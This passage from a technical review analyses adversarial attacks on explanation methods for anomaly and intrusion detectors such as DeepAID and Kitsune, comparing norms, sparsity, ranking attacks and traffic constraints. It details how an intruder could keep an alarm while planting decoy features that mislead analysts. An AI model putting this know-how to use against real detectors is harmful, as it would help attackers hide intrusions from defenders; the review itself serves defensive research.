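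The computer has to store every intermediate reference, so memory use grows linearly with the number of iterations. Each iteration already contains a gradient, so the attacker also needs second derivatives. Kitsune's autoencoders are small enough for this to be practical. The more serious problem is that the derivative treats the selected features as fixed, so it doesn't show how to make DeepAID select others.

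Athalye and colleagues avoid unstable loops by considering only inputs that the loop would leave unchanged. This doesn't work for DeepAID, because if its search leaves an input unchanged, the detector usually already classifies that input as normal, and there is no alarm to explain.

A smooth substitute deals with the selection. Instead of keeping one feature, the attacker's version could give feature $i$ a weight that depends on its product $p_i$ of gradient and input:

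$$w_i=\frac{e^{p_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\tau}}$$

For the original input in the two-feature table, $\tau=0.1$ gives weights of 0.52 and 0.48. The attacker gets a useful gradient, but the smoothed explainer mixes the two features, while the real one keeps only the first. With $\tau=0.001$, the first weight is 0.9999, so the smoothed explainer nearly matches the real one, but its gradient nearly vanishes except very close to a tie.

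If the attacker runs the real search forwards and uses the substitute only for the gradient, a poor choice of $\tau$ does less damage, though the attack may need more steps because each gradient is slightly wrong. Athalye and colleagues often use an even simpler substitute, which would treat the search's output as equal to its input. This would be useless for DeepAID, because the explanation is the difference between the two and its derivative would always be zero. The single-step formula would be a reasonable substitute if the attacker used it only for the backward calculation.

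An attacker can handle the noise from random starts by drawing many starting points, running the search from each and looking for a perturbation that works on average. Athalye and colleagues studied a defence that randomly switches off neurons, which its developers had tested with a single gradient step. Averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each step reduced accuracy to 0%. Han and colleagues did not average in this way when they tested the random start, so their test shows only that noise weakens an attack that doesn't account for it.

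The computation needed for averaging grows in proportion to the number of draws. Averaging also favours the typical case, so a perturbation that works on average may fail on the one alert that matters to the intruder. Averaging derivatives misses jumps, because a step function has a slope of zero on both sides of the step. To detect when the explainer selects a different feature, the attacker has to average differences in the explainer's output.

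Averaging over noise does not fix an attack that has a bad objective. Tramèr and colleagues studied a defence that recognises adversarial images by how their scores change under noise. Its developers had already tested it against averaging, and claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack's objective so that the attacked image's class scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The defence then detected 17% of attacks without averaging, and none when the attack also averaged over the noise.

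The least biased option is to use no approximation and instead perturb the anomaly, run DeepAID and keep whatever changes the list most. Estimating the slope for each of Kitsune's 115 features takes 116 runs, so an attack of 100 steps needs 11,600 runs, or 232,000 iterations of the search, for every anomaly. That is slow, but Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take ten times as long does not make a defence more robust. The method can still stall if small changes leave the list as it was, so its failure would not prove robustness either, though it would be much better evidence than the failure of an attack on a different explainer.

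### Attacks on explainers of graph neural networks

Graph neural networks classify data made up of nodes and the edges between them, such as users of a social network and their friendships. Some explainers for these networks also solve an optimisation problem for every input. GNNExplainer gives each edge a mask value between 0 and 1, then adjusts the values by gradient descent to make the masked graph support the network's prediction as strongly as possible. The edges with the highest values form the explanation. Attackers have dealt with this optimisation in several ways.

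*Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations* (Fan, Jin and colleagues, 2021) first shows that GNNExplainer can expose an ordinary attack. Adding fake edges changed the predicted class of about 95% of the target nodes, but the explainer tended to rank those edges near the top. The paper then introduces GEAttack, which adds edges that change the prediction and stay out of the explanation. An inner loop imitates the explainer's optimisation, and an outer loop uses the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to the resulting explanation. Fan and colleagues report that GNNExplainer was much less likely to reveal these edges. Like the joint attacks on image classifiers, GEAttack changes the prediction, so it differs from an attack that leaves an alarm in place.

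Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, kept the prediction fixed. In their example, a network flags a user as malicious. If the user adds connections to innocent people and is still flagged, the explainer may identify those connections as the reason and cast suspicion on them.

The attacker in Li and colleagues' study knows the explainer's loss function and the original list of edges, but not the model's weights or architecture. The attack may not delete any edge on that list, because that would make changing the explanation trivial. They tried two methods. One scores each possible change by its effect on the explainer's loss, which is simple but, as they acknowledge, not directly connected to the attacker's goal. The other simulates how the explainer learns its mask and tries to lower the values of the edges originally listed. It therefore targets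 the top-K set, unlike Han and colleagues' objective. Changing two edges could replace 70% of the edges in an explanation.

GXAttack, introduced in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024), avoids the inner search by attacking a different explainer, PGExplainer, which trains a model in advance to score edges. The attack holds that model fixed and differentiates through it. The attacker knows everything about both the network and the explainer. Zhong Li (2025), in *Trustworthy anomaly detection for smart manufacturing*, reports tests on artificial graphs with known correct explanations. On one dataset, flipping an average of 5.6 edges lowered the Jaccard similarity between PGExplainer's explanation and the correct one from 0.64 to 0.38, while changing only 0.2% of the predicted labels. Flipping 15 edges at random had almost no effect on the similarity.

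The same perturbations also worked on GNNExplainer, which runs a search for each input. In one run on the same dataset, the similarity between its explanation and the correct one fell from 0.711 to 0.397. An attack computed on an easier explainer can therefore damage a search-based one, although Han and colleagues had little success when they tried this.

The size of that drop is misleading, however. In the same test, the accuracy of an explainer that picked edges at random fell from 0.170 to 0.096, a loss of about 44%, which matches GNNExplainer's. Random selection doesn't use the model, so its loss cannot come from the perturbation's effect on the model. Part of GNNExplainer's drop therefore probably comes from the altered graph itself. On the other five datasets, the random explainer lost a smaller share of its accuracy than GNNExplainer did, so the attack seems to have had some effect.

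These results show that an inner search alone does not make an explainer robust, but they don't refute Han and colleagues' argument about the starting point. In GNNExplainer, the graph is part of the loss at every step, so changing the graph changes the whole optimization problem. Adding an edge is also a large change compared with shifting a traffic statistic by 2% of its range. DeepAID falls in between, because its loss depends only slightly on the anomaly but its reset brings the anomaly's values back each time. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent attack on DeepAID, so its robustness to any of these stronger methods is unknown.

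## How the norm and sparsity change the result

Han and colleagues ran their gradient attack on DeepAID only under the ℓ2 norm. An intruder might instead control only a few features, or shift all of them slightly, and DeepAID's lists could change little in one case and a lot in the other. Published results on this are hard to compare because papers use "ℓ2 attack" and "sparse" to mean different things.

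### Four separate choices

Anyone who tests an attack on explanations must choose a norm for the budget, a measure of how much the explanation changed, a limit on how many features the attacker may edit, and the length K of the list. In the following original example, each choice can determine whether the attack appears to succeed.

Six sensors measure the same temperature, and the autoencoder replaces each reading with the average of all six. One day they read (0.80, 0.80, 0.22, 0.22, 0.50, 0.46). The average is 0.50, so sensors 1 and 2 are 0.30 too high, sensors 3 and 4 are 0.28 too low, and the top-2 set is {1, 2}. The attacker then raises sensor 5 by just over 0.06. This raises the average by 0.01 and moves all four large errors to about 0.29, with those of sensors 3 and 4 now slightly larger. The top-2 set becomes {3, 4}, even though the attacker changed only sensor 5, which is in neither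 set. The score rises slightly, from 0.338 to 0.341, so the alarm continues.

An attacker who may edit every sensor can get the same result by lowering sensors 1 to 4 and raising sensors 5 and 6, each by just over 0.015.

| Edit | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 5 only | 1 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| All six sensors | 6 | 0.090 | 0.037 | 0.015 |

The edit to sensor 5 alone is smaller in ℓ1, while the edit to all six sensors is smaller in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. An ℓ1 budget of 0.07 allows only the edit to sensor 5, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02 allows only the edit to all six.

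The lists before and after the attack have a Jaccard similarity of 0 with K = 2 and 1 with K = 4, where both lists are {1, 2, 3, 4}. After the edit to sensor 5, the cosine similarity between the two gradients is 0.996. The same perturbation could therefore count as a complete success, a complete failure or a negligible change, depending on the measure.

### What an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 allows

Han and colleagues equate K = 10 with 10% of the features, which implies that their copy of Kitsune had about 100 features rather than the original 115. Changing $k$ features by the same amount $a$ gives an ℓ2 norm of $a\sqrt{k}$. With a bound of 0.2, an attacker can change all 100 features by 0.02 each, ten by 0.063 each, or one by 0.2. Han and colleagues' attack changes only the top-K features in each iteration, so its perturbations are probably sparser than the norm bound requires.

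A random start with a noise scale of 0.02 typically has length $0.02\times\sqrt{100}=0.2$, which equals the attack's budget. However, random noise is much less likely to change a ranking than an attack of the same length.

With 100 features, any perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of at most 0.02, or an ℓ1 norm of at most 0.2, also fits within the ℓ2 budget of 0.2. If Han and colleagues had found the worst perturbation for every anomaly, their average similarity of 0.91 would therefore be a lower limit for those two budgets too. That limit would not apply to an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, which allows every feature to change by 0.2 and the perturbation to reach an ℓ2 norm of 2.

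### The "ℓ0" and "ℓ2" attacks on DeepAID

Han and colleagues also tried two attacks that do not follow a gradient. DeepAID's original objective measures the distance between the anomaly and its normal reference in two ways, by Euclidean distance and by the number of differing features. Each attack targets one of these measures and tries to make DeepAID select irrelevant features, meaning those absent from its explanation of the unaltered anomaly. The attacks are named after the distances they target, so their names do not indicate the budget.

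The "ℓ0 attack" adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to half of the irrelevant features. With 100 features and K = 10, it slightly changes 45 features. The "ℓ2 attack" picks one irrelevant feature at random and sets it to 0.8 times the largest value in the anomaly. The "ℓ2 attack" is therefore the sparse one, the opposite of what the names suggest if read as budget norms.

The table compares typical sizes for 100 features between 0 and 1. The last row assumes that the chosen feature starts at zero and that the largest value is 1.

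| Test | Features changed | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack at a budget of 0.2, spread evenly | 100 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Gradient attack at a budget of 0.2, one feature | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Noise test, scale 0.01 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| "ℓ0 attack", K = 10 | 45 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| "ℓ2 attack" | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In a separate noise test, Han and colleagues add Gaussian noise to every feature and compare the lists before and after. The "ℓ0 attack" is a milder version of this test, since it adds noise of the same scale to fewer features and leaves the listed ones alone. Both it and the "ℓ2 attack" choose features at random rather than search for a damaging perturbation, so they measure typical behaviour and could miss a much worse case.

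In the noise test, DeepAID's lists changed less than any other explainer's. For the attacks on its distances, Han and colleagues describe DeepAID as very robust to the "ℓ0 attack" and better than the other explainers under the "ℓ2 attack". Strengthening either attack had little effect on DeepAID.

Several of the other explainers had further disadvantages, which makes the comparison less informative. LIME and LEMNA fit a simple model to random samples around the input, so their lists differ between runs on the same input. LIME, LEMNA and DeepLIFT also need a classifier to explain, so Han and colleagues trained one on 5,000 normal inputs and 5,000 anomalies to imitate Kitsune's decisions. These three methods explained the imitation, so a change in their lists may come from the imitation, the explainer or the attack.

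Another baseline, which takes its reference from the training data, was highly sensitive to noise, presumably because a small change can make a different training point the best match. After DeepAID, the methods least sensitive to noise were DeepLIFT and COIN, which trains a linear classifier to separate anomalies from normal data. These tests also do not compare against a plain saliency map of Kitsune's own score.

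According to Han and colleagues, the explanations resist the "ℓ0 attack" because they use gradient × input instead of the gradient alone. This protects features close to zero. Suppose an irrelevant feature has a value of 0.02 and a gradient of 1. Noise might raise its value to 0.03, but its product would still be far below that of a feature with the same gradient and a value of 0.5. A feature with a value of 0.9 gets almost no protection, because its product is nearly as large as its gradient.

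DeepAID becomes more robust to the "ℓ2 attack" as K grows. They attribute this to DeepAID updating only a few features in each iteration, so a large change to one feature does not necessarily disturb the others.

Arithmetic may account for much of that trend. The altered feature has become truly anomalous, so Han and colleagues ignore it when they calculate the similarity. Suppose it enters the list and pushes out one of the original features, while everything else stays the same. The second list then shares K − 1 of the K original features, so the similarity is 0.80 for K = 5, 0.90 for K = 10 and 0.95 for K = 20. An explainer that always lost exactly one feature would appear more robust with longer lists.

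Ignoring the altered feature is reasonable if the aim is to test the explanation of the rest, but an intruder would want that feature listed as a decoy. Han and colleagues describe the "ℓ2 attack" in general as altering a few features, though their experiment alters one. With K = 5, five decoys could fill the whole list. Every entry would correctly describe the altered input, so the list would not be an error by DeepAID, but the analyst would still not see the cause of the original alarm.

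### Attacking the ranking instead of the distance

An attacker can change the list of top features by targeting either the list itself or the whole attribution. Chen and colleagues compared a ranking attack with a distance attack on classifiers. Both attacks had an ℓ2 budget and had to keep the predicted class. The ranking attack minimises the total gap between the features on the list and those off it. Under the distance attack, more than half of the networks they trained kept at least 90% of their top features. Chen and colleagues warn that an attack this ineffective can give a false impression of robustness.

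Han and colleagues' gradient attack also maximises a distance between saliency maps, so this warning applies to it. It is hard to predict how much a ranking attack would have gained, because the difference varies greatly between datasets.

Chen and colleagues base their defence on thickness, their measure of how stable a ranking is. Let $h_{ij}(x)$ be the attribution of feature $i$ minus that of feature $j$, and let $x(t)$ move in a straight line from the input $x$ at $t=0$ to a perturbed input $x'$ at $t=1$. For a pair in which $i$ originally ranks above $j$, the thickness is

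$$\tilde\Theta_{ij}=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\int_0^1\mathbf{1}\big[h_{ij}(x(t))\ge0\big]\,dt\right]$$

This thickness is the average share of the line on which the two features keep their order, so it lies between 0 and 1. The indicator function $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ has no useful gradient, so Chen and colleagues replace it with the gap $h_{ij}$ itself. The result is easier to optimise but depends on the scale of the score. Doubling an anomaly score doubles every gap and the thickness without changing any ranking, so a user can compare two detectors by this version only if their scores have the same scale.

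Averaging over many lines is expensive during training, so Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound that needs only the original input:

$$\Theta_{ij}\ge h_{ij}(x)-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|H_i(x)-H_j(x)\|_2$$

Here $H_i$ is the $i$-th row of the Hessian and $\varepsilon$ the ℓ2 budget. The bound suggests making the gaps wide and the Hessian small. Their training method, R2ET, does this by adding two terms to the usual classification loss:

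$$\min_w\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}-\lambda_1\sum_{i\le k}\sum_{j>k}h_{ij}(x)+\lambda_2\|H(x)\|_2$$

The sums cover all pairs with one feature on the list and one off it. Chen and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a form of adversarial training, in which a network learns from deliberately perturbed inputs, but it avoids the computation needed to find the perturbations. They published the final version in 2024 as *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*.

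The table gives the percentage of the top eight features that stayed in the top eight on three tabular datasets: census records (Adult), a bank's marketing records (Bank) and criminal justice records (COMPAS). Each cell gives the result of the ranking attack first, then that of the distance attack.

| Training | Adult | Bank | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 / 87.7 | 83.0 / 94.0 | 84.2 / 99.7 |
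| Softplus in place of ReLU | 97.4 / 97.5 | 95.4 / 95.5 | 99.5 / 100.0 |
| Adversarial training | 68.4 / 91.4 | 80.0 / 88.4 | 84.2 / 90.5 |
| R2ET | 92.1 / 92.7 | 80.4 / 90.5 | 92.0 / 99.9 |
| R2ET without the Hessian term | 97.5 / 97.7 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 99.2 |

For the ordinary network on COMPAS, the distance attack barely changes the list, with a Jaccard similarity of about 0.99, while the ranking attack lowers the similarity to about 0.73. On Adult, the choice of attack can reverse a comparison between networks. Adversarial training appears better than ordinary training under the distance attack but is almost 20 points worse under the ranking attack. Chen and colleagues suggest that one reason for its poor results is that they used a fast form of adversarial training, which finds each perturbation in a single step.

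The tabular results do not strongly favour full R2ET. It does worse than ordinary training on Bank, and replacing ReLU with the smoother softplus beats it on all three datasets. R2ET without the Hessian term does very well on Adult and Bank. Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to thickness, because the network with the most stable lists also had the greatest thickness, whichever method produced it.

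Adapting R2ET to an autoencoder takes more than swapping the loss. Reconstruction error is never negative, so where the reconstruction is perfect, the score is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. All attributions are then tied, and R2ET has no top features to protect. The explanations that matter are those of anomalies, but an unsupervised detector has no anomalies in its training data. R2ET would therefore need artificial anomalies for training, and the resulting stability might not extend to real ones.

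### How the norm shapes a perturbation

Most research on sparse perturbations concerns predictions and not explanations, but part of its mathematics applies to both. Suppose that the attacker's objective has gradient $w$ at the current input. Croce and Hein give the steepest step for three norms in *Mind the Box* (2021). Under an ℓ∞ budget it changes every feature by the full amount, under ℓ2 it changes each feature in proportion to $w$, and under ℓ1 it puts the whole budget on the feature with the largest entry of $w$. For norms in between, equality in Hölder's inequality gives

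$$\delta_i\;\propto\;\operatorname{sign}(w_i)\,|w_i|^{1/(p-1)}$$

If a feature's entry in $w$ is half the largest, its change is 50% of the largest change for $p=2$, 25% for $p=1.5$, 10% for $p=1.3$ and 0.1% for $p=1.1$. The perturbation becomes more concentrated as $p$ approaches 1, but every feature with a nonzero gradient still changes as long as $p > 1$.

For an attack on an explanation, $w$ might be the gradient of the gap between two attributions. In the example with four sensors, closing the gap between sensors 3 and 4 gives $w\propto(0,0,1,-1)$. The steepest perturbation then changes only those two sensors, by equal amounts, whenever $1<p<\infty$, so the choice of norm in this range doesn't affect its sparsity. The norm would matter more in a detector where the gap depends on many features to different degrees.

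Limits on the features can also make the ℓ1 step less sparse. If every feature must stay between 0 and 1, the step cannot always put its whole budget on one feature. It moves the feature with the largest gradient entry to its limit, then the next, until the budget runs out. Croce and Hein calculate the average number of features this step changes when the input values are evenly distributed between 0 and 1. Their formula gives about 1.2 features for an ℓ1 budget of 0.2 and 4.7 for a budget of 2. Traffic statistics are unlikely to be so evenly distributed. For instance, a count near zero can rise much further than it can fall.

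Earlier ℓ1 attacks handled these limits badly because they first shortened the perturbation to fit the ℓ1 budget and then clipped each feature to its range. Suppose the input is (0.9, 0.5), the budget is 0.4 and the attack proposes (1.4, 0.7). Shortening first gives changes of 0.35 and 0.05, and clipping at 1 reduces the 0.35 to 0.1, so the attack uses only 0.15 of the 0.4 budget. The exact projection, which finds the nearest point that satisfies both limits, gives changes of 0.1 and 0.2. Croce and Hein show that the old method prevents the attack from reaching part of the permitted region, and that earlier work had overestimated the robustness of classifiers to ℓ1 changes.

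Croce and Hein's own attack, ℓ1-APGD, uses the exact projection. It begins by changing a fifth of the input values at once, then changes fewer as its best perturbation becomes sparser. One version starts with three times the permitted budget, then uses twice the budget, and finishes within it, because good perturbations are easier to find in a larger region. These techniques could also help an attack on explanations, but Croce and Hein measured only whether the classifier's prediction changed.

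Comparisons between norms also depend on the bound researchers choose for each norm. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each, Croce and Hein cite bounds of 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. If the change is spread evenly across the image, these bounds allow about 0.004, 0.009 and 0.031 per value. None of the three sets of allowed changes contains another, so robustness within one does not guarantee robustness within another.

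In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary $\ell_p$ Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) avoid this problem by holding the effect of the attack constant instead of its size. For each network, dataset and norm, they choose the budget that reduces accuracy to a third of its normal value, then compare the shapes of the perturbations. They test values of $p$ from 1 to 2 on nine image classifiers and four datasets.

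One of their measures of sparsity, the Hoyer measure, is

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}-\|\delta\|_1/\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

The sparsity score is 1 if only one feature changes and 0 if all change by the same amount. Tiny changes have little effect on it but count fully toward ℓ0. For 100 features, DeepAID's "ℓ2 attack" scores 1, its "ℓ0 attack" about 0.5 and the noise test about 0.2.

Sparsity did not rise steadily as $p$ fell to 1, but had a peak near $p=1.3$. For adversarially trained networks, this peak was the overall maximum. Duhme and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to a change of algorithm, since they used ℓ1-APGD at $p=1$ and AFW for larger values. On most networks, ℓ1-APGD at $p=1$ changed more pixels than AFW did at $p=1.01$, although the two norms are almost identical. The change of algorithm cannot explain a fall in sparsity between $p=1.3$ and $p=1.01$, because they used AFW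 at both values. Limits on pixel values may contribute, because they force a concentrated perturbation to spread. Choosing the ℓ1 norm therefore does not guarantee the sparsest perturbation. Duhme and colleagues, too, attacked predictions rather than explanations.

Finding a perturbation that changes the fewest features is NP-hard, as *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) notes, so attackers use approximations. Croce and Hein's *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) combines a limit on the number of changed pixels with an ℓ∞ cap on each change. This combination would suit an attacker who controls a few sensors and must keep each reading plausible. Another version avoids changing pixels in uniformly coloured areas, where a change would stand out. The equivalent attack on a detector would change only readings that normally fluctuate.

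*Sparse Attacks for Manipulating Explanations in Deep Neural Network Models* (Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that changes a classifier's explanation but not its prediction, while editing as few features as possible. On images and tabular data, it could hide the $k$ most important features by changing fewer than $k$ of them. The edit to sensor 5 in the six-sensor example shows how this can happen with an anomaly detector, where one reading affects the errors of all the others. Limiting the number of editable features therefore protects the list less than one might expect.

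### When the norm enters during training

The norm used in adversarial training can affect how sparse the explanations are. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the worst perturbation raises the loss by approximately ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Training against such perturbations therefore penalises that ℓ1 norm, which tends to push many entries of the gradient towards zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) uses this argument to explain why adversarially trained image classifiers have sparse saliency maps. By the same reasoning, training against an ℓ1 budget would penalise only the largest entry of the gradient, which would tend to even out the attributions.

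A sparse saliency map is easier to read, but its top-K set is not necessarily more stable. If only three features have large attributions and K = 5, the last two places go to features that are almost tied near zero, and a small perturbation may replace them. The set would be more stable with K = 3. A fixed K can therefore make the explanations of a robust network look fragile.

Training against one norm may also fail to protect against another. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* reports that classifiers trained against ℓ∞ perturbations were not robust to sparse ones. Duhme and colleagues, by contrast, trained against $\ell_p$ perturbations with $p$ drawn at random between 1 and 2. Sparse attacks on those networks had to change a much larger share of the image, and for some networks almost all of it.

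### Comparisons that nobody has run

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have compared attacks on the explanations of an unsupervised anomaly detector under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ bounds, using the same anomalies and explainer. Han and colleagues' tests don't provide this comparison because their ℓ2 attack follows a gradient, their dense noise and single-feature changes are random, and the three kinds of perturbation differ in size. If DeepAID is more robust to one of them, the reason could be the norm, the size or how the attack selected features.

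No published work tests a ranking attack on such a detector either, or a sparse attack that searches for the most damaging features. No published test varies K while holding the perturbations fixed, which would separate a real gain in stability from the effect of list length alone. Duhme and colleagues' procedure would suit all of these tests. For example, one could find the budget in each norm that lowers the average Jaccard similarity to 0.5 while preserving every alarm, and then compare what an intruder could do within those budgets.

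The most realistic norm depends on the system. For a machine with separate sensors, ℓ0 counts how many sensors the attacker has to compromise. It has no such meaning for Kitsune, because every packet affects many of the statistics that Kitsune uses as features. Changing even a few packets therefore changes many features, and an ℓ0 budget of one or two features may describe changes that no intruder could make.

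## Tests on intrusion detectors and on defect maps in images

Under a norm bound, an attacker can set every feature independently to any value near the original. An attacker who edits a PDF file, sends packets or tampers with a camera image faces different limits. Most published tests on such data use supervised classifiers, and in some the attack targets only the prediction, so any observed change in the explanation is a side effect.

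### Features that cannot change slightly

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared six explanation methods on four supervised classifiers. Two detect malicious Android apps, one detects malicious PDF files and one finds vulnerable source code. The PDF classifier uses 135 features, such as the number of fonts and sections, and converts them to binary values.

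Each binary feature of a PDF either stays the same or changes by 1. The ℓ2 budget of 0.2 from Han and colleagues' test of DeepAID would therefore allow no valid change to a PDF. An ℓ∞ budget below 1 would also allow no change, while a budget of 1 or more would allow every feature to change. The only informative budget is a limit on the number of changed features.

Gradients are also less necessary here, because changing one or two of 135 binary features gives only 9,180 alternative inputs. A tester could run the explainer on all of them and find the worst case exactly. Allowing up to three changes raises the number to about 410,000. An attacker can't necessarily produce all of these inputs, since adding an unused font is easy but removing the section that carries the malicious code may not be possible.

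Warnecke and colleagues included robustness among their criteria because an attacker could submit inputs that mislead, corrupt or slow down the explainer. They considered such robustness poorly understood and based their analysis on attacks on image classifiers by Zhang and colleagues and by Dombrowski and colleagues, which provide little evidence about binary features.

In all four tasks, Warnecke and colleagues also found features that strongly influenced the predictions but were unrelated to security. A correct explanation can therefore look strange, which makes it harder for an analyst to recognise a manipulated one. An unsupervised detector may have the same problem, since it can learn accidental patterns in its normal data.

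### What a sender of traffic can change

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) describes in detail the limits on what an attacker can do to a network flow, a statistical summary of one connection. In the main experiments, Zaro attacks the predictions of four supervised classifiers and uses two unsupervised detectors as baselines. Zaro does not test explanations, but an attack on them would face the same limits.

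Zaro lets the attacker change 42 of the 82 features. These describe the number, size and timing of the packets the attacker sends, the duration of the flow, and totals and rates for the whole flow. The attacker may not change the server's responses, the protocol fields, the TCP flags or the initial window sizes.

The budget is an ℓ∞ bound on features that Zaro has converted to a logarithmic scale and divided by their standard deviation $\sigma$ on that scale. A change of the full budget $\varepsilon$ upwards turns a raw value $x$ into $x'$, where

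$$1+|x'|=(1+|x|)\,e^{\varepsilon\sigma}$$

For $\varepsilon=0.05$, the median factor $e^{\varepsilon\sigma}$ across the 42 features is 1.18, so a count of 100 packets can rise to 118, while a count of 1 becomes 1.36 and rounds back to 1. For $\varepsilon=0.2$, the median factor is 1.9, and Zaro considers this budget plausible for an attacker who controls packet sizes and sending rate. For $\varepsilon=0.5$, the median factor is 5.0, and Zaro treats this budget as a stress test.

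The same budget allows quite different changes when features are scaled linearly from 0 to 1, as they are in DeepAID. If packet counts range up to 100,000, a budget of 0.05 allows a change of 5,000 packets, so a count of 100 could rise to 5,100. For large counts, the logarithmic scale allows larger changes. A count of 80,000 could rise to about 94,400 on the logarithmic scale, but only to 85,000 on the linear one. Anomalies often have extreme values, so the choice of scale can matter as much as the choice of norm.

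After each perturbation, Zaro projects the flow back towards valid traffic by clipping each value to its range in the training data, rounding counts to whole numbers and putting each minimum, mean and maximum in order. Zaro checked eight identities, such as the rule that bytes per second equals total bytes divided by duration. All the original test flows satisfied them, but at a budget of 0.05, between 74% and 81% of the perturbed flows, even after projection, broke an identity involving a changed feature.

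Zaro then repeated most of the attacks, recomputing the dependent features after every step, and they remained about as strong. At a budget of 0.5, a search that queries the classifier directly had reduced detection by a convolutional network to 18.7%. With the identities enforced, detection was 20.7%, and the difference was not statistically significant. An attacker who accounts for the identities from the start may therefore lose little by satisfying them. But a flow that satisfies all eight might not correspond to packets that anyone could send, and the totals and rates also depend on how the victim responds.

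Limits on which features an attacker controls can matter more. For the linear detector, where $R_i$ is row $i$ of the residual matrix and $g_i$ is feature $i$'s gradient, it is easy to calculate their effect. Let the columns of $B$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the changes an attacker can make. The ℓ2 budget needed to make features $i$ and $j$ tie becomes

$$\varepsilon_{ij}=\frac{|g_i-g_j|}{2\,\|B^{\top}(R_i-R_j)\|_2}$$

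for gradients of the same sign. This original result can never be lower than the unrestricted budget, because multiplying by $B^{\top}$ cannot lengthen a vector. If the denominator is zero, no budget is enough.

In the example with four temperature sensors, the smallest attack swaps sensors 3 and 4 in the ranking. An attacker who controls only sensors 1 and 2 can't do this, because those sensors affect the errors of the other two equally. The attacker can still change the list from {1, 4} to {2, 4} by lowering sensor 1 and raising sensor 2, each by just over 0.075. This is three times the ℓ∞ change that the unrestricted attack needs. The score falls only from 0.315 to about 0.304.

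One of Zaro's two unsupervised baselines is an autoencoder trained on benign flows, with reconstruction error as its anomaly score. At a threshold that flags 1% of benign traffic, it detected 4.6% of attack flows, averaged across six attack families. The other, an Isolation Forest, detected 10.5%. An intruder facing either detector would rarely need to falsify an explanation, because most attack flows raise no alarm. Kitsune detected 85% of the anomalies in the Mirai recording, so an attack on its explanations would matter more.

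The experiment also shows that a transfer attack, like the one on DeepAID, can be weak. At a budget of 0.5, the convolutional network still detected 75.8% of flows under attacks computed on a substitute network, four times as many as under the search that queried it directly.

### Repairing the traffic after an attack

In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) measured changes in explanations. They attacked a supervised neural network on four collections of network traffic, with full access to the model. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every feature by ε in a single step to make the classifier wrong. FGSM targets the prediction, so any change to the explanation is a side effect.

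They then repaired the result by returning values to their permitted ranges, restoring the order of minimum, mean and maximum, setting TCP-only fields to zero in flows that don't use TCP, and recomputing features that depend on others. SHAP credits each feature with its average effect when added to different combinations of the other features. At a budget of 0.1, the cosine similarity between the SHAP attributions before and after the attack was 0.171 without repair and 0.285 with it. Part of the damage to the explanation therefore came from changes that the repair rules forbid.

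The comparison does not show how well an attacker restricted to valid traffic would do. FGSM computed its step without regard to the rules, and the repair then undid some of it. Of the inputs the network had classified correctly, the attack caused 63.7% to be misclassified before the repair and 51.5% after it. Zaro found no significant loss of effectiveness for attacks that enforced the identities throughout. The datasets and models differ, but the contrast suggests that testing with an attack repaired afterwards underestimates what an attacker can do. The repair also does not keep the perturbation within the original budget.

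El-Mahmoud and colleagues also tested protocol-aware versions of four explainers. The table gives the average cosine similarity after attack and repair.

| Explainer | Standard, budget 0.01 | Standard, budget 0.1 | Protocol-aware, budget 0.01 | Protocol-aware, budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.695 | 0.285 | 0.698 | 0.166 |
| LIME | 0.043 | 0.160 | 0.666 | 0.098 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.316 | 0.827 | 0.480 |
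| DeepLIFT | 0.204 | −0.069 | 0.810 | 0.516 |

The improvement in DeepLIFT is the most relevant to anomaly explanations because the two versions differ only in their reference. The standard version compares each input with a vector of zeros, while the protocol-aware version uses a real training example that scores close to the classifier's decision threshold. A realistic reference may therefore make an explanation much more stable. However, DeepAID chooses a new reference for each input, so an attacker may be able to change the reference as well.

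Some of the low similarity values probably have causes other than the attack. LIME's explanations depend on random samples, and its similarity was lower at a budget of 0.01 than at 0.1. Without a comparison at a budget of zero, one can't tell how much of the change comes from the attack.

The attack also changed the predicted class of about half the inputs at a budget of 0.1, so the average may include flows that no longer raise an alarm. El-Mahmoud and colleagues' "class-equivalent" Jaccard similarity of top-k lists may avoid this problem, since its name suggests that it covers only inputs that kept their class. For protocol-aware DeepLIFT, it was 0.868 at a budget of 0.01 and 0.608 at 0.1. They do not report k, and they leave attacks aimed directly at the explanation for future work.

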